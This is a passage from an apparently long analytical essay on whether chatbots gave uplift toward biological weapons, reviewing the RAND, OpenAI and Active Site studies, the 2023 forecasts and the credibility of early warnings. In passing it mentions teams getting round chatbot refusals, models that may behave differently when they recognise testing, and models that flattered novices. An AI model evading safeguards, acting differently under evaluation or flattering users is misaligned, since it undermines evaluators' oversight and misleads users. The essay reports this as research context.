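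Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). At a two-day meeting, they heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores and then gave their final scores. RAND also calculated a "viability" score, the square root of the biological score times the operational score, which penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.

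| Average score | Internet only | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Both chatbots | p-value, both against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

The teams with chatbots did slightly worse on viability, but the difference was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The usual threshold for significance is below 5%. None of the 12 plans came close to a score of 7, the lowest that RAND called satisfactory.

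Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting the actual gap of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The study would probably have missed a chatbot that improved plans by half a point. Their main finding, that planning an attack "currently lies beyond" the capability of these chatbots, is therefore stronger than the scores support.

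The chat logs and interviews give RAND's finding some support. Teams using chatbot A complained that it refused so many questions that they went back to Google, and some teams using chatbot B lost time checking its answers. But a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the information, and RAND did not test a version without safeguards. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group. He thought this might be an overstatement, since the teams had only written plans.

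RAND added three unusual teams, all with chatbots. The members of two of these teams knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. RAND gave no inexperienced team the internet alone, so these results don't show whether chatbots help novices. The demonstrations of 2023 had the same flaw. The third team knew how to get round chatbots' refusals and scored 5.24, the best result of all. Judging by its logs, it seems to have done so well because it read academic papers carefully. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

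### The result Casagrande gave the Senate

Seven weeks before RAND published, Casagrande had given senators a different account of the results. He wrote in his December statement that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that the scientific side showed no significant difference. He was well placed to know, since Gryphon had helped design the exercise and supplied 18 of its 45 participants. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

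In the published report, the operational advantage was 0.31 points and far from statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues did not mention the earlier account, so the report does not explain what changed.

The most likely explanation for Casagrande's use of "significantly" is that he had only the chatbot A teams in mind, since he referred to "a frontier LLM" in the singular. Those teams beat the internet-only teams on operations in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, with an average lead of 0.88 points. But that lead had a p-value of 0.14, and even if the chatbot made no difference, they would win all three untied scenarios one time in eight. Or he may have seen the experts' initial scores, before their two-day meeting, or used "significantly" in its everyday sense. In a report on an experiment, though, the word implies statistical significance, which the published figures do not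 support.

RAND's null result was inconvenient for some of its own staff. Jeff Alstott, who oversaw the research programme that included the study, had been among those warning the Senate. RAND published the result anyway, which counts against the suspicion that its funders or policy work dictated its findings.

### OpenAI's 100 participants

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It gave a random half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and most finished in about three hours. Graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long people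 took and how hard they found the questions.

With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness. The students gained only 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not save time or make the answers more inventive. Part of the gain in completeness may come from the length of chatbots' answers, because a person using a search engine doesn't write down every detail.

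The warnings of 2023 were mostly about novices, but here the expert biologists gained more than the students. The biologists also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. It is therefore unclear from these results whether the biologists gained more because of their training or because of their version of the model.

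OpenAI called the gains "at most a mild uplift" and said none was statistically significant. The lack of significance depended on its use of a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which allowed for as many as 50 tests and would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. It made the correction because 50 tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce an average of two or three false positives even if there were no real effects. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

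Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done that. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who search through many measures without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI was testing one obvious question, whether a chatbot makes people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably innocent but had led OpenAI to underreport the danger.

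He is largely right about the correction. OpenAI itself wrote that in tests of this kind, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason to loosen the threshold rather than tighten it.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks and compared this to five coins all landing heads, which happens one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if chance had put a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on most of them. He also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 got a high score, compared with one of the 25 without. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 17% of the time, and he chose the task after seeing the results.

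An unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped experts a little to find information and write it up. That does not show that it made anyone more dangerous, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large a gain would matter. Walsh also criticised the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so people who knew very different amounts could get similar scores.

Gryphon, Casagrande's firm, wrote the tasks for OpenAI's study and scored the answers, and Casagrande was a co-author. Gryphon had also worked on Anthropic's red-teaming and RAND's exercise, so the three projects are less independent than they appear from having different publishers.

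### What officials would have learned by waiting

If the White House had delayed the order until February 2024, officials would have known that the chatbots of mid-2023 gave no large advantage in planning an attack on paper, and that experts might get a little help from a model without safeguards. OpenAI's most useful finding for them was that the internet held more dangerous material than its researchers had expected. The researchers thought a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. This supports screening DNA orders and weakens the case for controlling what chatbots say.

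Officials would not have learned from either study whether the next models would be more dangerous, because both tested models that already existed. Amodei's forecast was about 2025 and 2026. Neither study involved laboratory work. An official who worried mainly about future models could have read both reports and still recommended the same order.

Policymakers could have asked companies for an internet-only group without waiting for either study's results, because RAND published the design of its exercise in 2023.

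### Novices in a real laboratory

Active Site's trial tested the original fear much more directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, which developers use to stop dangerous conversations, so these filters cannot explain a poor result.

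The participants used harmless substitutes to attempt five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so.

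Almost everyone had expected higher completion rates. When planning the trial, the team assumed 40.4% with chatbots and 18.8% without. A panel of biologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast 27% and 12%. The panel overestimated the novices and wrongly expected chatbots to more than double their completion rate. These errors are a reason for some caution about expert forecasts of uplift, including those from 2023.

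The low completion rates greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. If chatbots really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had about a 39% chance of detecting this by a standard approximation, or about 29% with the stricter test that the team actually used. The team's own estimate was 36%, for an effect slightly smaller than a doubling. With five completions in the internet-only group, the chatbot group would have needed 13 for a significant result, but a doubled rate would produce only about ten on average. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

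The result is still meaningful evidence against the claim that chatbots double the success rate, though it is far from a refutation. Nine people completed the central tasks, four in the chatbot group and five in the other. If chatbots doubled the rate, about two thirds of the successes should have come from the chatbot group, and this split would occur roughly 10% of the time. If chatbots made no difference, it would occur about 24% of the time. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 29%.

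Other results from the trial favored the chatbot group. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot users also finished about six days sooner and did at least slightly better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, though the stages within a task are not independent, since participants had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones.

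The team combined the five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated chance of any benefit was about 85%. For completing all three central tasks, the same model gave an estimate of only 1.32, so the 1.42 should not be multiplied by itself for each task. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a result planned in advance.

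The best estimate from this trial is that chatbots give a modest benefit, but the data are nearly as consistent with no benefit. The trial therefore proves neither the 2023 claim that chatbots would soon turn novices into capable laboratory workers nor the claim that they add nothing to a search engine.

The setting also made the work easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. Half of these novices were studying biological subjects, which gave them an advantage over most of the public.

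The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The trial's design gives some protection against bias, because the team registered its main measure beforehand and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

### Why the chatbots did better on tests

The models available to Active Site's participants included OpenAI's o3, which had beaten 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's troubleshooting test. According to Transformer, the questions stump experts even when they can use the internet. The disappointing laboratory result was therefore not due to a weak model.

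The difference probably arises because experts wrote the test's questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice facing a dish of dying cells has to notice what is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. On one of the central tasks, the chatbots often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants who used chatbots requested their materials sooner than those who didn't, but their requests were not correct more often.

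Lack of practice with chatbots may also have contributed, although everyone had four hours of training. In cell culture, the heaviest users did no better than the lightest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Between weeks two and eight, chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped.

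The trial also provided some evidence against the view that tacit knowledge is a nearly impassable barrier. Advisers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create false security by relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. Chemistry tolerates more error than work with living material, so the case doesn't apply directly. The cell culture result supports their argument better, but it covers only one skill, and nearly everyone failed at the rest of the central sequence.

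### What the companies decided

In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI activated extra biological safeguards as a precaution. Both later expressed more concern, though they were still uncertain. According to Transformer, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, which set stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic did not think the model needed the fourth level, but added that it was "not sure" how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world.

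The virology test measures how well a model answers questions, and Active Site's completion rates measure what novices did. When a company says that a model is on the cusp of a threshold, it is judging what such measurements mean. The judgement may well be sound, since the company can see unpublished tests, and adding a safeguard before the danger is certain is reasonable. But outsiders should not count the safeguard as further evidence of the danger. Esvelt did something close to this in his 2025 slides, when he listed OpenAI's higher risk rating among the signs that models had become more dangerous.

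Anthropic's judgement about the fourth level is particularly hard to assess because outsiders have no official definition to check a model against. Transformer reported that the company had still not officially defined the level, although it had promised to do so by the time its models reached the third.

Critics have found other faults in the developers' evaluations, and not all of these critics think the companies exaggerate. By 2023 leading models already scored almost perfectly on two of the most common biology tests, so those tests could no longer show whether newer models were more dangerous. Models also increasingly seem to recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave differently as a result. Transformer found that when Google and Anthropic had experts try to get biological help from more recent models, the models generally sped up experts' work but confused novices with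 flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement.

Walsh raised the problem of who pays for the tests. Readers will suspect a conflict of interest when a company funds tests of its own product, but independent researchers may not get access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Marcus added that company reports are not peer reviewed, and said he would have sent OpenAI's back for revision.

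The companies rely so much on question-and-answer tests because they cost far less than laboratory trials. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biosecurity and AI, summarised an essay by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who helped create the virology test. He estimated that such tests cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a laboratory trial with adequate statistical power costs millions. He conceded that a multiple-choice test may not measure whether someone could make a working pathogen. He therefore recommended using tests to monitor new models between the larger trials.

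### How the 2023 forecast fared

Some parts of Amodei's written forecast of July 2023 have held up better than others. He expected AI systems to improve quickly at specialised biology that is hard to look up. They did, and the virology test is good evidence of it.

He also saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models would fill in all the pieces an attacker was missing. At the start of that window, in mid-2025, they had not done so for the novices in Cambridge. Casagrande's shorter-term forecast was less accurate. He had written that the chatbots of 2023 might make too many errors to support a long scientific plan, but that the next year's models would overcome this problem unless someone prevented it. Two years later, chatbots were still directing novices to the wrong materials.

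The most alarming part of Amodei's forecast was that many more people would gain the technical ability to carry out a large attack. No published experiment has shown this, but the experiments ended too early to rule it out. Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, eleven months before the forecast period did, and *Five Things* reported in June 2026 that Götting still considered it the only sufficiently large study. Models improved a good deal in those eleven months, so a comparable trial with 2026 models might come out differently.

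Amodei seemed to place the change in the future. In June 2026, a month before his deadline, he signed an open letter on DNA screening that warned of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". The letter had many signatories and may not reflect exactly what he believed, but if he had thought the barriers had already fallen, he would have had good reason to say so when asking Congress to act.

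Two features of the forecast make it impossible to score fully. He predicted a risk, and a single outcome can't show how large a risk was. If he meant a 20% chance, the event should fail to happen four times out of five even if he was right. He also made the forecast conditional on nobody adding safeguards, and his company and others then added them. Those safeguards seriously complicate any argument based on the absence of a large attack. They are less of a problem for the question of ability, because Active Site tested chatbots with their safety classifiers switched off.

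That argument would be weak in any case. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, out of more than 209,000 terrorist attacks, and the typical biological attack killed nobody. At that rate, we should expect about two in any three-year period. If AI had doubled the rate, we should expect about four, but we would need to see six to make a clear case that anything had changed.

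Amodei's spoken remarks at the hearing have held up less well than what he wrote. His remark about a possible danger in 2024 was so vague that almost no result could contradict it. But he also called the risks "likely" within two to three years. A senator who took him at his word could reasonably have expected someone to show by July 2026 that a chatbot could enable novices to do this work, but nobody had.

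## Whether the early warnings damaged credibility

As of July 2026, the evidence still fell well short of supporting the boldest warnings of 2023. By overstating weak evidence, the advocates who gave those warnings may also have made people less likely to believe later warnings that had better evidence.

The early warnings damaged credibility only if people discount later warnings because of who gives them or because they sound like the earlier ones. Someone who reads RAND's null result and decides that the chatbots of 2023 added little has responded to evidence, though that change of mind is easy to mistake for a loss of trust.

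Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots give attackers serious help. If she believes experts are four times as likely to raise the alarm when a danger is real as when it isn't, a warning should raise her estimate to 50%. If she concluded from the events of 2023 that they are only 1.5 times as likely, the same warning should raise it to about 27%, and the 23-point difference measures the loss of credibility.

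The damage to credibility would be smaller if the warning came with a published controlled study, because readers could check the method themselves. It should be largest for warnings that people have to take on trust, and biosecurity has many of those. In September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott told senators that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state actors had tried to use biological weapons on a "strategic scale", according to CNAS. Most people who heard this could not check it because the record was classified.

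Damage to credibility would look different in each audience. Scientists would reject later studies by pointing to the 2023 exercises instead of to faults in the new work. Among officials, the best evidence would be someone citing the earlier exaggeration, in a memo or at a hearing, as a reason to drop a measure. To detect damage among the public, pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after the warnings and separated people who had heard them from people who hadn't. A single poll showing little concern would not show damage, since the respondents might never have been worried.

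### What the critics blamed

In a September 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos and colleagues came fairly close to blaming the MIT exercise. They traced it from a news story in *Science* through a "slew of reports" to Rishi Sunak's warnings, the declaration at his AI safety summit and Biden's executive order. But they claimed only that the reports had helped make policymakers aware of the issue, which is fair.

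They thought that hype rarely helps anyone manage a risk, and that the debate about AI was drawing attention away from other biological dangers. They did not argue that people had stopped believing warnings. That would be almost the opposite complaint, because a warning draws the most attention when people believe it.

They also wrote that specialists had been trying to avoid both "apathy and hyperbole" for more than two decades, and cited worst-case exercises for policymakers from 2001 and 2021. If exaggeration was already common in 2001, it is hard to blame the resulting distrust on the 2023 warnings. A State Department arms-control bureau sponsored the article, so at least one part of the government was still paying for advice on the subject.

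Peppin and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence that December, criticized the exercise more directly for having no internet baseline. They opened their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers with a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. Even so, they wrote that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible" and asked for better tests of each new generation of models. They found the evidence thin, but they did not say that the early warnings had made anyone less willing to listen to later ones.

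In their review, they found that AI safety researchers and specialists in biological risk seldom cited each other's work, which may be another source of distrust. A weapons specialist who thinks AI researchers have ignored decades of relevant scholarship may doubt even their carefully worded claims.

The clearest example of lost trust comes from the writer 1a3orn, who traced the citations behind the case against open-weight models and then demanded a higher standard from anyone relying on secret evidence. This is the reaction to expect from a careful reader if the early warnings damaged credibility. But it is only one writer's reaction from 2023, before the better evidence existed.

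By early 2026 the doubters were giving other reasons. The specialists Transformer interviewed pointed to the rarity of biological attacks, and most worried more about trained scientists than novices. None of those it quoted cited the 2023 warnings as a reason for doubt. About a year and a half earlier, one of them, Hailey Wingo, had co-written the Bulletin article that criticized the hype. She now worried that existing AI systems could help attackers plan the release of a pathogen, and thought this might be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing one.

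### Officials kept listening, with one possible exception

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, rejected the main claim of 2023 but did not lose interest in biological risk. In January 2024 it concluded that language models did "not significantly increase the risk" of a bioweapon at that time, because they offered nothing that was not already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues quoted this conclusion to support their own view. In June 2026 the commission's newsletter (NSCEB, 2026) promoted an open letter to Congress in which AI executives and others asked for mandatory DNA screening.

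CNAS reached a similar position in August 2024. It asked whether the warnings of Amodei, Sunak and Harris were true and concluded that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. It still recommended stronger screening, regular tests of AI models and, in the long term, possible licences for a few biological design tools.

The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but later asked for DNA screening and tests of advanced models. This suggests that the 2023 warnings had not discredited the subject among officials, because the administration had strong political reasons to drop it.

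One decision suggests that the early warnings did damage credibility. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which AI developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a powerful new model before release. According to *Five Things*, the reviews focus on cybersecurity, and biology is "conspicuously" out of scope. Officials may have left biology out because they no longer believed the warnings. They may also have thought cyberattacks were more urgent, or preferred to address biology in the policy on high-risk research that followed in July. The omission alone does not show which explanation is right.

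### The open letter of June 2026

The letter that NSCEB promoted appeared two days after Trump's order. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised it. Besides the AI executives and DNA makers, FAI's list of signatories includes people from both sides of the 2023 dispute. Esvelt signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote both the paper on marginal risk and Peppin's review, and Aviya Skowron, head of policy at the open-model group EleutherAI.

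This is good evidence that the quarrel over the early demonstrations had not made cooperation impossible, but much weaker evidence that the sceptics had come to believe the warnings. The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", so a person could sign while thinking that chatbots add nothing beyond what a search engine provides.

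The careful wording might be a sign of damage, since organisers who expected Congress to trust warnings about AI would have had less need to explain that the case for screening didn't depend on those warnings. But the organisers may just have been describing the evidence accurately, or choosing wording that many people could sign. Josh Wentzel of FAI called the measure "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

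According to the rest of that Fortune headline, the executives were warning Congress that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". They had warned only of a "real possibility" that barriers of knowledge would erode, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted the full sentence further down in the article. Headline writers had overstated the MIT exercise in a similar way. Advocates can therefore lose credibility with the public over claims they never made, and more careful language would only partly protect them.

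A second letter that month, from Australians for AI Safety, asked for mandatory screening in Australia and was backed by 141 people and 12 organisations. *Five Things* reported the letter along with a survey by MIT FutureTech, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. This suggests that experts still take warnings about AI seriously. But the survey covered AI risks in general and does not show whether belief in the biological ones has risen or fallen since 2023.

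### What false alarms do to later warnings

Researchers have studied the "cry wolf" effect mostly with weather warnings, and their results conflict. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, after allowing for other factors. We should expect this pattern if people had learned to ignore warnings, but the economists did not observe whether anyone had ignored one.

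In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone, within weeks of 17 weather events, about what they had done. Their estimates imply that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower where a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. But after the researchers allowed for other factors, people in those counties were not significantly more likely to think that false alarms were common. About 65% of all respondents rated them as very rare. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they had not noticed, so other differences between the counties may explain the result. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

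A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States online. The false-alarm rate in their counties averaged about 87%, but respondents guessed 39%. The actual rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more warnings, including false ones. In the survey, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess it.

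All three of these studies compared people or places that may have differed in other ways. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, ran a controlled experiment. Participants repeatedly used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's copy of a press release, PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. The release also reported that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that stated a probability.

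False alarms can therefore reduce compliance, but probably by less than the fable about the boy and the wolf suggests.

### How a siren differs from a forecast

These studies are only a rough guide to warnings about AI, because people cannot learn from false alarms in the same way if they cannot tell which were false. A household may receive several tornado warnings a year and learn within an hour whether each was right. Amodei gave one forecast, and even after its deadline nobody could fully judge whether it was right.

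The National Weather Service is also a single source with a long record, but the 2023 warnings came from an academic, AI companies, consultants and politicians. An official who felt misled by one of them might distrust only that source, or everyone who talks about AI and biology. The weather studies do not show which is more likely. Officials also have staff who can examine the evidence behind a warning, whereas a family deciding whether to shelter has a few minutes.

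The main fault in 2023 was that the evidence was overstated, not that no attack happened. The public seem to recognise this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, and 35% described a warning that had no good basis. A candid forecast of a danger that never arrived would be the first kind. The phrase "widely accessible" in the MIT paper's abstract is closer to the second.

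The resemblance to a siren could grow, though, because AI companies now assess biological risk for one model after another, and the public may start to treat each announcement as another test of the same alarm. That could erode trust, as it has in Carnation, a town where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

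### The cost of saying nothing

An advocate who waits for proof also risks losing credibility. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both tornadoes that arrived without a warning and warnings that no tornado followed. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings.

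Advocates who had waited for a controlled study showing that chatbots enable novices to do the laboratory work would still have been silent in July 2026. If someone had used a chatbot to carry out a major attack by then, people would have asked why experts who saw alarming results in 2023 had not disclosed them. The experts could have answered that their evidence was weak, but few people would have accepted that excuse after an attack.

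But advocates could have warned policymakers without exaggerating. Anthropic's own summary and Sandbrink's paper had both included plain caveats alongside their concerns. Amodei could have given the senators a probability, such as a 20% chance within three years, and told them that nobody had yet compared chatbots with search engines. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism and build trust.

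A more careful warning would probably have attracted less attention, which helps explain why careful warnings are rare. An advocate who exaggerates gets most of the attention, while everyone who works on biological risk shares any loss of trust. Each advocate therefore has less reason to be careful than others in the field would like.

### What can be blamed on 2023

The argument that the early warnings damaged credibility lacks a control, as the demonstrations did. Nobody can observe how people would have received the evidence of 2025 and 2026 if the warnings of 2023 had been more modest. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning volunteers to read either the strongest claims of 2023 or a cautious version, then showing both groups RAND's null result and the later virology test and asking how worried they were. The experiment would show whether overstatement can make people discount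 later evidence, though not whether it did so in Washington.

The early warnings did some damage to the MIT paper's scientific reputation. Peppin and colleagues were still using it as an example of a study without a baseline 18 months after it appeared, and 1a3orn's distrust came directly from reading work that cited it. The damage to Esvelt's own reputation seems limited, since AI companies kept consulting him and some of his critics' allies signed a letter with him.

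The null results are a simpler explanation for most later scepticism. They alone would have given a careful reader doubts in 2026, even if everyone had spoken cautiously in 2023. Some scientists may also trust the advocates less than they otherwise would. The case that officials trust them less is weaker, because both administrations kept acting on biological risk and the one notable omission has other plausible causes. The reactions of specialists and officials are very weak evidence about the public, who mostly saw the warnings in headlines.

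## How much evidence officials and advocates should demand

The demonstrations of 2023 shared a weakness, but people used them to support measures that ranged from research on testing to compulsory insurance.

| Demonstration | Comparison group | Published data | Outcome measured | Claim made | Measure supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casagrande's White House briefing, April | None | None until a press account in August 2024 | Whether an expert could get a recipe and gather ingredients | A chatbot had supplied the recipe | None reported |
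| MIT classroom exercise, June | None, and students could also search the web | Summary of the groups' reports, without chat records | Information gathered on paper in an hour | Models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" | Outside testing, removing papers from training data, universal DNA screening |
| Anthropic's red-teaming, July | Older versions of the model, but no people without one | Short summary, then an outline of the method in December | Accuracy of a model's answers | Substantial risk of wider access to large attacks within two to three years | Security for chips and models, tests before release, research on testing |
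| Llama 2 experiment, October | The same model with its safeguards, but no search-only group | Paper describing the method and scores | Key information collected in one to three hours | Releasing weights "will trigger" the spread of dangerous knowledge | Liability and compulsory insurance for developers |

None of the four demonstrations included a comparison group of similar people using only a search engine. How much this matters depends on the policy. Research on testing costs little and does no lasting damage if the warning is wrong, whereas compulsory insurance could have ended open release for small developers. An official who demanded the same evidence for both would either block the research or approve the insurance too easily.

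### A break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true (a different *p* from the one in the earlier formula for expected harm). Let *L* be the extra loss to expect each year if it is true, *r* the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's yearly cost. The measure is worth adopting if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the warning is true, AI adds 0.1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, so *L* is $10 billion. A measure that prevents 10% of this loss saves $1 billion a year. If it costs $50 million a year, it is worth adopting when *p* is above 5%. A measure that costs $20 billion to save $1 billion isn't worth adopting even if the warning is certainly true.

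To justify the $20 billion measure, its supporters would have to show that the loss was larger or that the measure prevented more of it. Better evidence of uplift alone could not justify it. In 2023 people argued mostly about *p*, but they should have examined *r* just as closely. For example, taking papers out of the training data may prevent very little if users can paste them into a conversation, however dangerous chatbots are.

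### From test results to expected deaths

An official who wants a better figure for *L* has to estimate the risk of attack from test scores. Righetti's GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), does this for one type of attack, in which one to five people acting on their own engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

Righetti's model has six parameters. The first is the number of people in each of three groups: biologists with laboratory PhDs, science graduates and everyone else. The next three are the share of each group who could make a known virus in a laboratory, their chance of being caught or stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that an attack spreads into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti based his estimates on past attacks, comparable events in other fields,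 forecasts and interviews. He put the chance of such an epidemic without further help from AI at 0.15% a year, with 2,000 expected deaths.

Righetti then supposed that controlled trials had found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus by ten percentage points, for instance from 1% to 11%. He also supposed they had found that it helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance would rise to about 1%, and expected deaths to 14,000. He valued the extra 12,000 deaths at about $8.75 million each, a US government figure, which gives an *L* of roughly $100 billion.

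Much of this increase comes from assumptions Righetti made beyond the trial results. He assumed that AI would double the success rate of the PhD biologists and raise that of people without science degrees tenfold. He also assumed it would make people outside the PhD group twice as likely to try, which a laboratory trial of skill can't measure. When he raised only the graduates' success rate, to 10%, total expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year.

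His 90% range for expected deaths in the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. Their broad agreement adds only modest support because they had read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own figures. Some of their ranges for individual parameters did not overlap.

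*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes mapping a model's capabilities directly to risk as desirable but not feasible, because the links between them are too complex. It therefore relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does, and also uses language models as simulated experts.

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did not show respondents an estimate first. They asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. If each such epidemic killed 100,000 people, that increase would mean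 1,200 more expected deaths a year, or about $10.5 billion at Righetti's value per life. The true figure would be higher, because many such epidemics would kill far more people.

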